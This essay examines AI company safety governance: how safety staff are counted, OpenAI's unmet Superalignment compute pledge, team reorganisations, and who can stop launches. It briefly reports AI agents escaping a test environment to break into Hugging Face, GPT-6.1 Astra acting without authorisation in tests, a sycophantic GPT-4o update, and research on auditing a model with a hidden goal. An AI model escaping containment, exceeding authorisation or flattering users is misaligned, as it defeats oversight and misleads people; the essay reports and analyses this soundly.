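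OpenAI has shown that some commercial secrets can be disclosed. In November it published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite the "competitive sensitivity" of the figures. Outsiders still can't verify the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code, as InfoCom explains.

Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chip maker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He accused Amodei of thinking AI so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Huang argued that companies that want safe AI should develop it in the open. Open development lets more people find faults, but a company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back if somebody finds a dangerous fault.

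### Does only release teach safety?

Amodei similarly argues that a pause in building models in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". OpenAI goes further in its case for iterative deployment, arguing that companies also need to release models to learn how people will use and misuse them.

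Researchers need reasonably capable models to study dangerous capabilities. This is a reason to build a model, and perhaps to let a limited group use it, but not to launch it to everyone on a particular date. Amodei drew many of his lessons from the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The claim that building teaches safety could also justify building every new model, because each one could teach something. Amodei partly answers this by calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If so, companies could learn a great deal before they train the next model. A waiting period like Anthropic's gives them some time for such study, although 14 days is very little for a new kind of system.

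The argument "we will only learn by releasing it" would, on its own, justify any launch. A launch committee that makes it should be able to say what it expects to learn, why testers can't find that out, and which result would make it withdraw the model.

### Does national security require fewer limits?

Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". OpenAI writes that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as "vital to their security and competitiveness". Neither company concludes that it should have fewer limits, and both proposed new ones in the same documents. The US government has come closer to favoring fewer limits. It demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose in its dispute with Anthropic, and President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according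 to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The government has a serious argument that China may get the most powerful systems first if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, and that America couldn't easily check whether China was keeping a promise to pause. China's response to Amodei's proposal gave little reason for optimism. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

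In November 2025 Huang said that China was nanoseconds behind America in AI and that America had to win by racing ahead. If the lead is that small, even a short pause could lose it. But his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money. thezvi thinks America's lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and Alberto also considers China far behind. None of them offers a measurement that would settle how large the lead is.

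Even if the lead is small, speed serves national security only while America keeps control of what it builds. A foreign state that steals a model's weights gets the model's capabilities without paying to train it. Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to prevent such a theft, so in this case slowing down may protect the lead. Some ways to hold China back also don't require American companies to hurry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists several that Amodei supports, including restrictions on exports of advanced chips and measures to stop foreign companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

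An elected government has a better claim than any company to judge what is necessary, and it sees intelligence that companies don't. But it has a stake in the answer when it wants the product for its own armed forces, and Huntington's critics would say it too can mistake a preference for a need. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Likewise, an official who says security rules out a particular safeguard should have to explain why to someone outside the department, such as a court or congressional committee that can read the classified evidence.

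## How many people work on safety, and where do they sit?

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, Williams and Freund suggested that it could at least have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals. Such a promise would mean little unless Anthropic also said which jobs it counted as safety work. People use "safety" for anything from research on deceptive models to blocking spam, so a company's safety staff can look tiny or large depending on which of these jobs are included.

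### One firm, four percentages

A hypothetical AI company with 4,000 employees might have 60 people doing alignment research, 40 testing models for dangerous capabilities, 200 working against misuse, and another 200 working on security and policy.

| Jobs counted as safety | People | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 60 | 1.5% |
| Plus capability testing | 100 | 2.5% |
| Plus work against misuse | 300 | 7.5% |
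| Plus security and policy | 500 | 12.5% |

The firm can say that one in eight employees works on safety, and a critic can put the figure at one in 67. Both can be right, depending on which jobs count as safety work. For someone who fears that a model will deceive its developers, the relevant figure is the 60 alignment researchers. A parent worried about chatbots has more reason to ask about the 200 people who work against misuse.

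The total workforce needs a definition too. If the firm pays 2,000 contractors to label its models' answers and counts them in its workforce, the same 500 people become 8.3% of 6,000. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI, for example, has hundreds of "AI tutors" who label Grok's outputs.

Part-time safety work also makes safety staff harder to count. If 400 engineers at the firm each spend a tenth of their time on safety, their work adds up to 40 full-time jobs. The firm could add 40 people to its count, add 400, or leave them all out.

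People also sometimes change a figure or its scope when they repeat it. In August 2024, Goldman published Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI had lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff. By October, Fortune was writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, without limiting the claim to AGI. The article *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* kept that limit but changed nearly half to more than half. Kokotajlo's estimate covered only work on AGI, so it can't support a claim about all of OpenAI's safety staff.

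### Counts at OpenAI and xAI

Most of the specific counts concern OpenAI and xAI, and reporters got them from former employees and other insiders rather than from company publications. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the size of Superalignment, a team OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk’s Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* (Wayt) covers the engineers who dealt with spam, influence campaigns and illegal content on X. *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* (Tom's Guide) relays a Financial Times report about OpenAI's ethicist.

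| Company and time | Number | Jobs counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before the departures of 2024 | About 30 | Safety of future AGI | Kokotajlo, to Goldman |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | About 25 | Superalignment team, after its two leaders left | Kahn |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | About 16 | Safety of future AGI | Kokotajlo, to Goldman |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | 1, who then left | Dedicated ethicists | Financial Times, cited by Tom's Guide |
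| xAI, most of 2025 | 2 or 3 | Preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons | Two insiders, to Siddiqui and colleagues |
| X, before Musk bought it in 2022 | More than 100 | Trust-and-safety engineers | Two insiders, to Wayt |
| X, after later layoffs | Fewer than 10 | Trust-and-safety engineers | Two insiders, to Wayt |

These rows can't be added together, because most of the Superalignment team were presumably among Kokotajlo's 30. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 about a year later, so the 25 people on Superalignment made up roughly 1.5% to 3.2% of the company. OpenAI now has roughly 10,000 employees and would need about 150 to 320 people on such work to have the same share, but these counts are too old to show whether it does.

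The xAI figure is striking, though it covers only one kind of safety work. Siddiqui and colleagues compare it with "dozens" of people on similar teams at OpenAI or other rivals. They don't name the other rivals or list the jobs, so the comparison is too vague to give a number for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), by Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, who work there, reports that the company's AGI safety team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to the time of writing. That is a total increase of about 90%, but the percentages don't show the team's size, which could have gone from 10 people to 19 or from 100 to 190.

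Anthropic's staff transfers are also hard to convert into a count of safety staff. In 2026 the company moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, or nearly 3% of its workforce if Andrew Trask's estimate of 5,400 people is right. Most definitions of safety staff would include the security engineers, but reliability engineers mainly keep the service running, which has little to do with whether the model is dangerous. Some of the 150 may also be among the people Anthropic said it moved off capability work when it delayed its next model.

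Transferring staff from capabilities to safety raises the ratio of safety to capability staff more than hiring the same number of new safety staff, because it also shrinks the capability side. If a company with 1,000 capability staff and 300 safety staff hires 150 more people for safety, it has 45 safety staff for every 100 capability staff. Transferring 150 people instead raises that to about 53. This can overstate the gain, though, because the people who transfer may need months to learn the work, and the company can quietly refill their old jobs.

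### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. If the team made up about 3% of the staff and received all of that computing power, each member would have had about six times the company average.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anywhere near 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and teams could request extra "flex" capacity in between. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team published one set of experiments, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

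Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, supported this account under his own name when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman and Kahn quote him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the pledge.

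The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. Another said the team had lacked computing power from the start. Several also believed that, despite the public pledge, Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power.

The wording of OpenAI's 20% computing pledge was ambiguous. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team. It called the team its main research bet but expected many others to contribute, so it could have counted the computing power they used towards the 20%.

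The phrase "secured to date" also limited the promise to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold by the fourth year, that amount would be 2% of the new total.

Even the loosest reading doesn't help much, because OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into the four years. It could have used the rest of the promised amount for other alignment work, but outsiders have no figures to check this. A better pledge would state an amount of chip time for each quarter, name the teams that may use it, and commit the company to publishing how much they used.

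### AI agents as safety researchers

Computing power matters more now that AI agents do some alignment research themselves. In an early test, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues gave an agent a model deliberately trained to have a hidden goal and asked it to find out what was wrong. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Those agents ran on older models, so today's agents would probably do better.

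A developer could therefore increase its safety research without hiring anyone, and a staff list would not show the change. But safety's share of the research could still fall, because capability researchers have agents too. Suppose the invented firm has 60 alignment researchers and 600 capability researchers, so that alignment has 9% of the research staff. If each alignment researcher gets 10 agents, each capability researcher gets 50, and an agent does as much work as a person, alignment's share of the research falls to about 2% with no change in staff.

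The agents' findings also need checking. An agent built on the model it investigates may share the fault it is looking for, or judge it poorly. A company that cites automated research as a reason to employ fewer safety staff should be able to say how many people review the results.

### OpenAI's separate teams

A separate safety team has its own leader and examines models that other people build. Embedded safety staff work inside the teams that build the models and usually answer to the same managers as the developers. Since 2024, OpenAI has broken up several separate safety teams and moved safety work closer to model development.

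OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team first. Days after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, it told the remaining members that it was reassigning them. When Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described how they wanted safety work to proceed, they stressed testing the models under development, with "a very tight feedback loop", more than theoretical work on how to control future ones.

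In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, the team Miles Brundage led, and moved its staff to other teams. It disbanded the Mission Alignment team in 2026. That team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, had become OpenAI's chief futurist and later left the company. Chloé Bakalar, the ethicist in the table, left after less than a year.

The largest change came in July 2026, when OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

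*OpenAI's Head Of Safety Is Reportedly Leaving As Part Of Company Reorganization* (Jackson Chen, Engadget, 2026) reports that Mark Chen's stated reason was to give safety staff an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches. This is a good reason. Suppose the scoring used in training accidentally rewards a model for hiding its mistakes. An embedded researcher might notice in the second week and fix it in an afternoon. A separate team that receives the finished model five months later may only be able to recommend a filter, because by then nobody wants to repeat the training.

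Meta had done this before OpenAI. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group that built its generative AI products. Keeping an ethics specialist doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Meta still had a chief ethicist when its staff wrote the chatbot rules that Reuters exposed in 2025, and the ethicist was among those who approved them.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

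In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

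OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, which the newspaper did not withdraw. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

Both sides describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, and they disagree only over whether these people still form a team. Constantin originally wrote that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has one, since all the leaders report to her.

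Someone needs to assess a model's total risk, because separate risks add up. Suppose a company refuses to launch any model with more than a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Three specialists each examine a different danger and estimate a 4% chance that it will lead to disaster. Each can approve the model, but if the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 11.5% (1 − 0.96³), more than twice the limit.

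Abilities can also be more dangerous together than separately. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to get out of a test environment, coordinate with each other and find a way into live systems. If a different reviewer assessed each of these abilities, they could all be judged tolerable without anyone considering what a model might do with all of them.

If Jain's office writes its own assessment of each model as a whole, OpenAI has kept the most important function of a separate Preparedness team. If she mainly collects the specialists' verdicts, the Financial Times' description is more accurate. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the date and author of one overall assessment made since July.

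### Is safety everyone's job?

Elon Musk goes further than OpenAI, arguing that safety is everyone's job, which would make a dedicated department unnecessary. The argument has some merit. The IAEA's panel also wanted individuals throughout an organisation to care about safety, and engineers who know that a safety department exists may stop looking for problems themselves.

By contrast, an xAI employee who left in early 2026 called safety a "dead org" at the company, in a Verge interview that Futurism quotes. Another former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk regarded safety measures as a form of censorship. Musk said that some people had left because he was reorganising the company to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Futurism and The Decoder rely on the same Verge interviews, so they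 don't corroborate each other. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a former engineer, Devin Kim, makes a similar but unproven allegation.

"Zero" is also an exaggeration if xAI had two or three people on its AI safety team. Siddiqui and colleagues collected more useful details. One person who worked on Grok's image generator said that users had often asked it to "undress" people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that the generator complied about 90% of the time. Two people said that safety teams at X had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact about their concerns. Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions.

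On this account, several people noticed the problem months before the scandal, but those who wanted to report it didn't know who was responsible. Making safety everyone's job risks this, because even an engineer who takes safety seriously may not know who is supposed to act on a warning.

A larger AI safety team might not have prevented the images, since the team focused mainly on harms such as cyberweapons. Siddiqui and colleagues report that a small group of senior staff in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behaviour held other important responsibilities. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving, and that same month xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led both research and safety, left in February 2026.

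After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one building models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children.

### What ethics staff told researchers

Interviews with people who do ethics work inside technology companies help to explain why a team's position matters. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) spoke to 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many described companies that dealt with ethical problems only after outsiders had complained, and whose performance measures gave staff little credit for preventing harm. Some did ethics work on top of their official jobs.

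*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied technology workers whose task was to bring ethics into product development. These workers found it hard to get attention in companies organised around launches and to express ethical concerns in the numbers that managers used to set goals. They also lost the knowledge and personal relationships they relied on because of frequent reorganisations. The researchers concluded that policy, practice and results were decoupled, in Meyer and Rowan's sense.

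Both studies relied on small groups of volunteers from the technology industry in general. Someone who designs defences against biological misuse at Anthropic may have far more influence than an ethics adviser at an advertising company. Even so, many safety staff would recognise the obstacles the studies describe. Leike complained that products took priority over safety, and OpenAI gave good test scores more weight than its expert testers' doubts when it launched the 2025 update that made its chatbot flatter users.

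The finding about reorganisations is especially relevant to OpenAI, which made at least four large changes to its safety teams between May 2024 and July 2026. Each change may have been sensible, but an employee who needs help to stop a bad training decision has to know whom to call and have enough standing to get a response. Both take time to rebuild after every change. If embedding works as OpenAI hopes, the company would benefit from keeping the new arrangement for a few years.

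### What embedding gains and risks

The main benefit of embedding safety staff in other teams is that they can influence decisions while a problem is still easy to fix. Embedded staff see experiments that never appear in a formal report, and they learn which of a model's oddities are harmless. Their colleagues are also more likely to take advice from someone who has helped them than from a stranger who arrives shortly before the launch. Superalignment struggled to get computing power, which suggests another advantage. A safety researcher inside a well-funded training team may be able to use its chips without making a separate request.

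The main risk of embedding safety researchers in the teams that build models is that nobody independent judges the model as a whole. An embedded researcher's manager probably has a launch date to meet and may decide the researcher's bonus. The researcher has also spent months helping to build the model and, like most people, will find it hard to judge their own work harshly. Tom's Guide adds that an independent team can push back against colleagues who are paid to make models more capable.

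Embedding safety staff in other teams can also hide disagreement. Fortune reports that before Mira Murati left OpenAI in 2024, she often had to settle arguments between its safety researchers and its commercial team. This meant that a senior executive heard both sides. When both sides sit in a single team, a manager can settle the same argument without anyone outside the team learning of it.

OpenAI's conduct since the July merger doesn't support the worst fears about embedding. With safety staff reporting to a research executive, the company paused training in August and September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Hugging Face breach happened in the same month as the merger, so the new structure is unlikely to have caused it. But the breach also put OpenAI under unusual pressure to be careful, so these few months are a poor test of how the arrangement will work when the company is under less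 scrutiny.

A company can combine the two arrangements. Nuclear engineers design safety into a reactor from the start, and the IAEA also expects a large operator to keep an independent internal unit that oversees their work. The invented firm could do the same by placing 80 of its 100 alignment researchers and capability testers in the teams that train models. The other 20 would form a separate unit with its own computing budget, write one overall judgement of each model, and receive no bonuses tied to launches. They would be too few to repeat all their colleagues' tests, but they could repeat the most important ones, look for dangers that no single speciality covers, and ask the embedded staff which of their objections managers had rejected.

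## Can a safety team stop a launch?

OpenAI's safety staff don't have the final say on a launch, whether they work in one group or within the training teams. The company's published rules leave that decision to the chief executive or someone he chooses. Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide responsibility differently, and at all three companies some powers are advisory and others are binding.

### OpenAI's route from test to launch

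OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps to take before launching a model that might cause severe harm. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, since refusals could hide what it can do. They put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a danger threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.

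Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The group only advises. The chief executive, or whoever he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who settles disagreements within the group. The chief executive can accept the remaining risk and launch against the group's advice. He can also decide without the group, which under the framework does not have the ability to "filibuster".

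One argument for this arrangement is that a single person is clearly accountable for the result. Another is that a committee able to delay a launch could also delay an urgent fix. But the same person is responsible for OpenAI's revenue and for keeping up with its rivals, so he has strong reasons to find the remaining risk acceptable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, has a rule that sounds stricter. It forbids the company to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment, so the chief executive still judges whether a model complies with the rule.

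Employees have one useful check on him. Any of them can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on capabilities and safeguards, with limits for very sensitive material, so they could find out if he overruled the group. The public is less likely to find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major deployment but doesn't promise to publish the group's advice.

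OpenAI writes that its conclusions from the safety reviews before internal use and public release "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That wording does not specify which conclusions the group sees.

### The board committee

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has more power than the advisory group. Sam Altman was a member when OpenAI set it up in May 2024, but he left that September, when it became an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, reported that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. The Preparedness Framework also lets the board reverse the chief executive's decisions.

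The committee's authority became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to challenge the change if OpenAI met certain conditions. The committee would belong to the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the business. It could require safeguards or halt a release, even one within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair could not be a director of the business but could attend its board meetings as an observer. On safety questions, the directors of the business would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

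This power is binding, and it is broader than any in the Preparedness Framework because the committee doesn't have to show that a model crossed a threshold. But Peters reported that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations, so it may hear about a tester's doubts only if the people who want to launch pass them on. When the conversion took effect, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not sit on the board of the business. The others had to supervise the launches of a company they were also helping to run.

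In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to test the allegation.

To stop a launch that the chief executive wants, a safety researcher at OpenAI would have to take a concern to the committee and persuade its members to use their power.

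### Anthropic's officer and Trust

Anthropic gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a formal part in the decision. The officer's job is to see that the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. From October 2024 until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, much as OpenAI's staff do, and the officer and the chief executive decided together whether the evidence was good enough. The officer's duties included approving launches, so the officer could refuse one, and the refusal was binding.

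Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the job in October 2024. A founder is much harder to ignore than a mid-level safety manager. But Kaplan also led the research that produced the models and owned a large stake in the company, so he was not independent of the launches he approved.

The officer enforces the policy, so a weaker policy gives the officer fewer grounds to refuse a launch. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which had been the clearest rule for an officer to cite if they thought a pause was needed.

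The Long-Term Benefit Trust has little direct say over a launch. Under the same earlier versions, Anthropic had to share its decision with the Trust and the board before launching, but it didn't need their approval. The Trust's binding power is over who sits on the board. Directors it chose could replace a reckless chief executive, but probably not fast enough to stop a launch a week away. The Trust can now also request outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which could produce evidence against a launch but can't block it.

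### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns the launch decision to committees. Under its 2025 versions, staff test whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", the point where it could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. If it has, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The model can go on general release only after an appropriate governance body accepts that argument.

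Formally, this power is binding. The framework's February 2025 version gave three examples of such bodies: an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It joined them with "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which council would decide on a given model, or what would happen if two of them disagreed. All three belong to Google. The framework doesn't specify a role for the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, although a board can overrule its managers.

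This vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that the frameworks were unclear about who had the final decision or a veto. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, in which staff outside the chain of command check that others followed the rules.

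The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for better risk management. Their scores measure what companies wrote, and a company's practice can be stronger than its documents describe. But an unwritten power to stop a launch is hard for a safety researcher to rely on when a senior executive wants to go ahead.

| Company | Person or body | Power over a launch | Advisory or binding |
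|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testers | Report what the model can do and how well the safeguards work | Advisory |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Recommends a launch, more tests or better safeguards | Advisory |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee | Makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk | Binding, unless the board reverses it |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Binding |
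| Anthropic (2024–25 policy) | Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves or refuses, together with the chief executive | Binding |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Hears about launches and can request review of Risk Reports | Advisory on launches, binding on its choice of directors |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Governance councils | Accept or reject the safety case | Binding |

All the binding powers in the table belong to executives, company councils or directors. Ordinary safety staff supply the evidence.

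### Four launches at OpenAI

The best-documented disputes and delays all come from OpenAI.

| Model | Warning | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff said they had about a week for the main risk tests | OpenAI's leaders | Launched on schedule |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI, which named no individual | Launched, then withdrawn from the third day |
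| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tests showed Critical cyber capability | OpenAI, which named no individual | Released with stronger safeguards and restricted cyber abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model did badly in alignment tests | OpenAI, which named no individual | Planned release shelved |

Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or his designee decides whether to launch a model, at least if the Preparedness Framework covers it. The rules don't show who argued for what before the decision.

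#### GPT-4o in 2024

GPT-4o was the first major model OpenAI launched after adopting the Preparedness Framework. In July 2024, employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed the framework's tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. One complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

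The staff in that account finished their tests, and the results allowed the launch. Nobody describes a safety team that recommended against the launch and was overruled. The staff complained about how little time they had, and a short testing period limits what testers can find.

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 long tasks, and a team can run and check 100 tasks a day. In a week the team checks 700 tasks and has about a 50% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰). In four weeks it checks 2,800, and the chance rises to about 94%. If an executive allows only one week and the team doesn't see the behaviour, it would probably approve a model it would have stopped three weeks later, even if it had a veto.

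GPT-4o may have launched with more persuasive ability than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that an analysis after the launch had found this. OpenAI's system card, published a month earlier, rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, which the company's rules permitted. The two accounts conflict, and outsiders haven't seen the later analysis.

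The same finding would have less effect now. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, saying it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The newer governance framework does cover "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after launch may work better than testing before it.

#### The flattering update of 2025

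In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or prone to flatter users and agree with them. Some expert testers had doubts about the update before launch, but the company didn't treat these as a reason to stop. It later explained that none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The testers' doubts were therefore almost the only evidence of the problem.

Giving the Safety Advisory Group a veto would probably not have helped. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot that praises bad ideas falls far below that threshold, so the group had no obvious reason to review the update.

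OpenAI changed its rules afterwards, promising to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, even when it couldn't measure the problems well and user trials looked good. Under that rule, a tester's hunch can in principle stop a release. Outsiders could judge how seriously to take the promise if OpenAI described an update it held back for this reason.

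#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was more careful with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that on the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal evaluation, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It published the warning the next day. OpenAI stopped work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

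OpenAI formally placed the model at Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted only the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The model went to selected organisations first, and OpenAI expected to offer it to paying ChatGPT customers within days.

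The warning clearly affected the launch, but OpenAI had to improvise part of the procedure. The 2025 framework lists the security controls that a High model needs, but for a Critical model it requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still planning that update on 18 August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), while some of Astra's training and evaluation continued under new controls.

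OpenAI can reasonably argue that those controls were the missing safeguards. But it was writing the standard in the same weeks that it was deciding whether Astra met it. A safety team has much less authority in that position than when it can cite a rule written a year earlier, before there was a product to sell.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had sometimes done things it wasn't authorised to do in internal tests.

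Of the four cases, this is the strongest evidence that safety tests matter at OpenAI, because the company gave up sales of a product it had planned for October. But a second public disaster so soon after the Hugging Face breach might have cost it more than the delay, so a chief executive who cared only about money could have made the same decision.

### What the four cases can show

Determining whether a safety team can stop a launch requires a case in which the team wanted to stop and the chief executive wanted to go ahead. None of the four cases clearly qualifies. The testers in 2025 had doubts, but OpenAI doesn't describe a formal objection from a safety team. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the safety staff may have forced a reluctant Altman to hold the model back, or he may have read the results and agreed with them at once. The model would have been held back either way, but the staff have real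 power only if they forced his decision.

The public record also leaves out most of the team's successes. Suppose a safety team objects to 20 launches in a year. Managers agree to delay 12 and overrule the team on 8, and 2 of those 8 go badly enough to reach the newspapers. The company announces one of the 12 delays. Outsiders then know of three disputes, two of which the team lost, although it won 60% of the time. Many of its successes would be small and dull, such as a feature that shipped in June instead of May with a better filter.

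Companies can bias the record in the other direction. A developer has good reason to publicise a launch it delayed for safety, and to keep quiet about an objection it overruled if nothing went wrong afterwards. Employees who know about the objection may be afraid to mention it. Four famous cases from one company aren't enough to correct for either bias, and they provide no evidence about Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

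These cases do show that warnings have sometimes changed what OpenAI released. They also suggest why 2025 and 2026 differed. The testers who distrusted the flattering update had only an impression, while the people who worried about Astra had test results and a published threshold that required action. This is a reason to write thresholds early, and for more kinds of harm. But OpenAI was also much more frightened in the autumn of 2026, so the thresholds may explain only part of the difference.

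### Signs of real authority

A written veto would be the clearest sign that a safety team can stop a launch. The policy granting it should name the person who holds it, the launches it covers and anyone who can overturn it. Anthropic's 2024 policy came close by making the approval of its Responsible Scaling Officer part of the decision. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, states that leaders can act without the company's safety advisory group.

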